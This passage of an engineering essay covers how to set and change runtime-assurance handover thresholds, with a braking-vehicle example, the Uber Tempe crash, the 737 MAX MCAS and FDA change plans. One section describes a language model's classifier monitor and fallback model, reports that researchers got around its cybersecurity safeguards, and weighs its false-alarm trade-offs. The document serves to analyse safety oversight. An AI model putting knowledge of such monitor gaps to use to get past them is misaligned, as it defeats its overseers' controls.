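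EASA's March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. Learned controllers that fly with little or no human intervention belong to a higher level of autonomy, which EASA covers only in a proposed version of the guidance from June 2026. The proposed version also adds reinforcement learning.

### Does the learned component still need its own assurance?

NASA and ASTM disagree about how much work a good threshold saves. ASTM accepts runtime assurance in place of design-time assurance or alongside it, and lists as one benefit that developers can use components that lack the usual development evidence. NASA's Brat and Pai would keep all of the learned component's assurance obligations. They argue that safety has to be shown for the whole system, and that a well-assured component provides a second line of defence against unforeseen dangerous interactions.

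Brat and Pai consider the gap smaller than it looks, because ASTM also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component. They reason that assurance objectives determine whether a design is poor. However, ASTM words this advice with "should", which the standard defines as a recommendation, so a designer could ignore it and still comply.

Some researchers take positions in between. Torens and colleagues expect runtime assurance to lower the assurance level required of the learned component, while the monitor has to meet the highest level the function requires. Nagarajan and colleagues draw on earlier work on autopilots to suggest partial credit for any assurance the component already has.

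The braking vehicle example shows why the quality of the network still matters. If 1 in 1,000 handovers fails, a network that needs a handover every hour would cause a missed detection once every 1,000 hours. With the same threshold, monitor and brakes, the network in the specimen would cause one every 100,000 hours. This supports NASA's view that the component needs evidence of its own. But if developers had to provide full conventional assurance for it, they could not use most of the networks for which they want runtime assurance.

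A workable compromise is to require evidence for each assumption in the threshold record about the learned controller. In the specimen, these assumptions are the 2 m/s² acceleration limit and the rate of one needed handover in 100 hours. A trusted limiter can enforce the acceleration limit without information about the network, but only driving data from the network itself can support the handover rate.

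## Change a threshold without losing its justification

A threshold record describes one version of a system. After engineers retrain the network, adjust the brakes or respond to complaints, the derivation in the record may no longer apply to the vehicle on the road.

When engineers lower a threshold without justification, they are usually responding to complaints about false alarms. On most days the road is dry, the delay is shorter than its limit and the distance sensor is accurate, so a vehicle that hands over at 26.4 m stops far from the obstacle. Passengers find this irritating, and an engineer lowers the threshold until they stop complaining. Routine tests still pass because they are run in the same mild conditions that made the braking look needless. The lost distance matters only when several values are near their limits together, which may not happen for years.

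Suppose the engineer cuts the threshold to 20 m. In the table, the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the brakes take effect, and any sensor error makes the obstacle seem farther away than it is.

| Conditions | Threshold of 26.42 m | Threshold of 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 0.4 s delay, exact distance | Stops 7.7 m short | Stops 1.3 m short |
| Dry, 0.5 s delay, 1 m error | Stops 5.0 m short | Hits the obstacle at 3.3 m/s |
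| Wet, 0.4 s delay, exact distance | Stops 2.8 m short | Hits at 4.6 m/s |
| Wet, 0.5 s delay, 1 m error | Just stops in time | Hits at 6.2 m/s |

Only the first row resembles an ordinary test day. Even 3,000 staged approaches without a collision in those conditions would give engineers no evidence about how the system performs in rain.

A threshold of 20 m would be too short even if the vehicle stayed off wet roads, because the dry-road threshold is 21.4 m. To justify 20 m on a wet road, the engineers would have to cut the total delay from 0.5 s to less than 0.14 s, and waiting for the monitor's next decision can alone take 0.1 s. The change adds risk and lets the learned controller drive for about 0.64 s longer per approach.

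A gradual change is harder to notice. Thirteen reductions of 0.5 m would bring the threshold below 20 m, but each would look trivial on its own. Reviewers should therefore compare every new value with the full derivation as well as with the previous value.

### Values that no longer match

A threshold can also become wrong without anyone deciding to loosen it. If the monitor uses 20 m while the simulator and the safety analysis still use 26.42 m, every simulated worst case ends safely, but the real vehicle can hit the obstacle at 6.2 m/s. More simulation would not reveal the mistake. To prevent it, engineers can have the monitor and the simulator read the threshold from one versioned file and cite that version in the safety analysis. They can also block the learned controller if the vehicle has a different version from the one cited.

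Updates to other components can have the same effect. If engineers soften the fallback's braking for comfort, so that it guarantees only 2.5 m/s², the wet-road threshold has to rise to about 30.5 m, and a monitor that still uses 26.42 m can switch too late. A larger network can also cause late switching if it slows the shared computer, even if it drives better than the old one.

Sites can legitimately use different thresholds if each value has its own derivation. A company might use 21.4 m in a desert town where the vehicle never drives in rain, and 26.42 m in a rainy port. But a vehicle that moves to the port with its desert setting can hit an obstacle at 5.5 m/s. Combined statistics can also make it look as if a single threshold achieved both few false alarms and few missed detections, when the desert fleet achieved the first and the port fleet the second.

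### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an automated test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes a rule called action suppression, which Uber had introduced out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

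The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. The operator received no alert at the start of this delay. If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the vehicle braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard only to soften an impact.

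The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it discarded her movement history each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 s before the collision, when the vehicle was travelling at 43 mph. Suppression lasted for the next second. The alert came 0.2 s before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 s before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 39 mph.

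Action suppression worked like a confirmation time, but the threshold included no extra margin for the delay. For the braking vehicle in the example, a one-second confirmation time would raise the wet-road threshold from 26.4 m to 46.4 m. If engineers left the threshold at 26.4 m, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s, faster than it was moving when the monitor first detected the danger.

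Removing the suppression would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe only modestly unless Uber had also raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase. Based on the recorded speeds, the vehicle was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the suppression began. If it had started braking at once, with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These rough figures ignore the chance that she would have left the vehicle's path in the time gained.

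The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators contributed. The investigators accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

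Uber had weakened two other protections. It had turned off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had also replaced its two-person crews with single operators, although the suppression relied on a person to react in an emergency.

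The misclassifications came from the perception software, which in automated vehicles typically depends on machine learning. People chose the one-second suppression and the braking limits as fixed rules. Better classification might have given the vehicle more time, but it would not have corrected the suppression rule.

After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in steps, tested the effect and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so this result does not show how many false alarms the change would have caused at the old speed.

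### The 737 MAX and an analysis that stopped at Revision C

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moves the horizontal stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack is high. It takes its values from a fixed lookup table, has no learned component, and is not a fallback. But its hazard analysis depended on how far it could move the stabiliser, just as the braking vehicle's threshold depends on the 2 m/s² acceleration limit.

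AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that Boeing raised this movement from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees in a cycle of roughly ten seconds, and allowed MCAS to activate in more situations. Flight tests had shown that the aircraft handled less predictably than Boeing wanted just before a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, traced the change through three versions of the software requirements:

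- Revision C had only high-speed values, and Boeing analysed the effects of failures for this version.
- Revision D added low-speed values during flight testing.
- Revision E was the version on the certified aircraft.

The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not revise the analysis when it extended MCAS to low speeds. An FAA spokesman gave the press a similar explanation. Calling one case the worst does not show that its analysis covers the others, particularly when the change gives the system more authority there.

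Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the aircraft's trim after each one. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on two aircraft, and both crashed shortly after take-off. The NTSB was concerned that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments.

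According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, people inside Boeing had raised both problems. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that the system was countering attempts to trim the aircraft. When an engineer asked about faulty sensor data, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either accident. A change procedure should require engineers to test such claims.

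Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a system with the same name was already flying on a military tanker. But the tanker's version used two angle-of-attack sensors, while the 737 MAX version used one at a time. The international reviewers also tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that the forces on its manual trim wheel did not represent those in the aircraft, so a simulator test of how easily pilots could correct the trim by hand would have been unrealistic.

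The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process's limitations led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The office also criticized Boeing for not submitting certification documents detailing the change, AINonline (2020) reported. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the rules for modified aircraft worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

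### Language models that hand over to a weaker model

Anthropic, an AI company, uses a similar switch for its language model Claude Fable 5. Classifiers act as the monitor, checking requests and outputs for dangerous uses in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If a classifier raises an alarm, a less capable model answers instead. The monitor, the main model and the fallback are all learned components. Anthropic has published accounts of two changes to these classifiers, one that made them stricter and one that made them less strict.

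At launch in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the fallback. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a stricter classifier within about two and a half weeks. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Researchers from a US government centre tested both the old and new safeguards.

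The second change loosened a boundary. At launch, Fable 5 handed over almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow specific harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered for harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology-related handovers fell by about 85%.

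These steps resemble a sound change procedure, but Anthropic gave no missed-detection rate from before or after the change, so the published figures do not show whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests. Handovers could have fallen because the retrained classifier separates harmful from harmless requests better, or because it lets more of both through. The 85% reduction covers all biology-related handovers, so false alarms may have fallen by a different amount.

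The fallback changed as well, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 in August. Rerouting reduces the danger only if the fallback gives an attacker much less help than the main model, so a more capable fallback needs a new assessment even if the classifier stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, conversations with Opus 5 can also switch to another model when a classifier blocks a request. The safety argument therefore has to cover more than one handover.

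Other decisions can depend on a threshold. On a help page, Anthropic explains that it bills certain requests blocked before the model responds, but only in the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. If a later change raised one of those rates, the company would have to reconsider its billing rule.

Handovers should also be visible to users, who can report a false alarm only if they know about it. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement about a safeguard that was invisible at first. Keeping it invisible had let the company target it more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms. Within days of the launch, Anthropic called that the wrong trade-off and announced a visible fallback instead.

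### A procedure for each change

If the braking vehicle's engineers receive a request to lower the threshold from 26.42 m to 20 m, they can handle it in eight steps.

1. Record the reason and the evidence for it. Complaints are a reason to investigate, but the engineers also need the number of needless handovers per hour and the conditions in which they occurred.
2. List every assumption and related threshold that the change affects, using the threshold record. Include anything that has changed since the last approval, such as a new network or new brake software.
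3. Repeat the derivation with current values. This rules out 20 m. But if new tyres guarantee 3.3 m/s² on wet roads and a faster computer limits the delay to 0.4 s, the threshold can fall to 22.84 m, more than half of the reduction requested.
4. Repeat the tests that relied on the old value, including the worst cases. The wet-road tests matter most here because the new value depends on the tyres.
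5. Have someone other than the requester approve the change. The approver should see the worst-case results for the old and new values side by side.
6. Release the threshold, software, simulator settings and safety analysis under one version number, to a few vehicles first.
7. Monitor the assumptions as well as the accidents. Every handover, including a false alarm, can reveal a delay longer than 0.4 s or brakes weaker than 3.3 m/s².
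8. Decide before the release what will trigger a rollback, and keep the complete previous version ready. Restoring only the old threshold could create a combination that nobody has tested.

Step 7 is necessary because accidents provide evidence too slowly. At the expected rate of one needed handover every 100 hours of driving, ten vehicles that each drive eight hours a day would have fewer than one a day between them, so collecting 300 would take more than a year. Even if all 300 succeeded, the result would show only that fewer than about 1 in 100 fail. By contrast, a single measured delay of 0.45 s would show that the derivation no longer holds.

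A rollback also needs its own check, because returning to 26.42 m is safe only if the assumptions behind that value are still true. If wear has reduced the fallback's braking to 2.5 m/s², the old threshold is wrong too, and the engineers have to stop the vehicle or use a longer distance.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers of medical devices with AI-enabled software a way to make some changes faster without skipping the analysis. Under its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Manufacturers can then make the covered changes after authorisation without a new marketing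 application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new application. It does not create legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

Such a plan moves much of the eight-step procedure ahead of the first release. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on the permitted changes and the tests for them, and the manufacturer runs those tests each time it makes a change. For the braking vehicle, a plan could let engineers recalculate the threshold whenever the guaranteed braking rate is between 3 and 4 m/s² and the maximum delay is between 0.3 and 0.5 s. The formula would give thresholds from 18.14 to 26.42 m, so even 20 m could become acceptable if measurements supported it. Changing the fallback, adding a confirmation time or raising the speed above 10 m/s would fall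 outside the plan and need a full review.

The limits have to apply to the assumptions as well as to the threshold itself. A plan that permitted any threshold between 18 and 27 m would allow the original mistake. The right limits can also catch changes that seem minor to the people making them. If Boeing had worked under a plan that limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees and high speeds, the expansion would have exceeded both limits and triggered a new analysis. But a plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw, and several permitted changes can interact. Engineers should therefore repeat the worst-case tests on the complete system after each change.

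There is a good case for adjusting a threshold quickly when the monitor is missing real dangers, because people remain exposed to them during the review. Speed matters even more when attackers are looking for gaps, as they do with language models. A slow procedure can also tempt people to get around it. If false alarms continue for months during a review, users may turn the monitor off, as one F-16 pilot predicted would happen with Auto GCAS.

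A change intended to improve safety can still cause harm. Uber suppressed braking to prevent dangerous manoeuvres, and Boeing expanded MCAS to improve handling near a stall. Tightening a threshold also has risks, since it causes more handovers, and sudden braking in traffic can cause a rear-end collision.

To address both concerns, engineers could tighten a threshold immediately, within a range they have already tested, and complete the full procedure by a fixed deadline. They would loosen it only after completing the new derivation and the worst-case tests. For example, if a wet-road test showed that the brakes delivered only 2.6 m/s², the engineer on duty could raise the vehicle's threshold to 30 m that day. Passenger complaints would not allow the same engineer to lower it to 20 m before the derivation and tests were complete.
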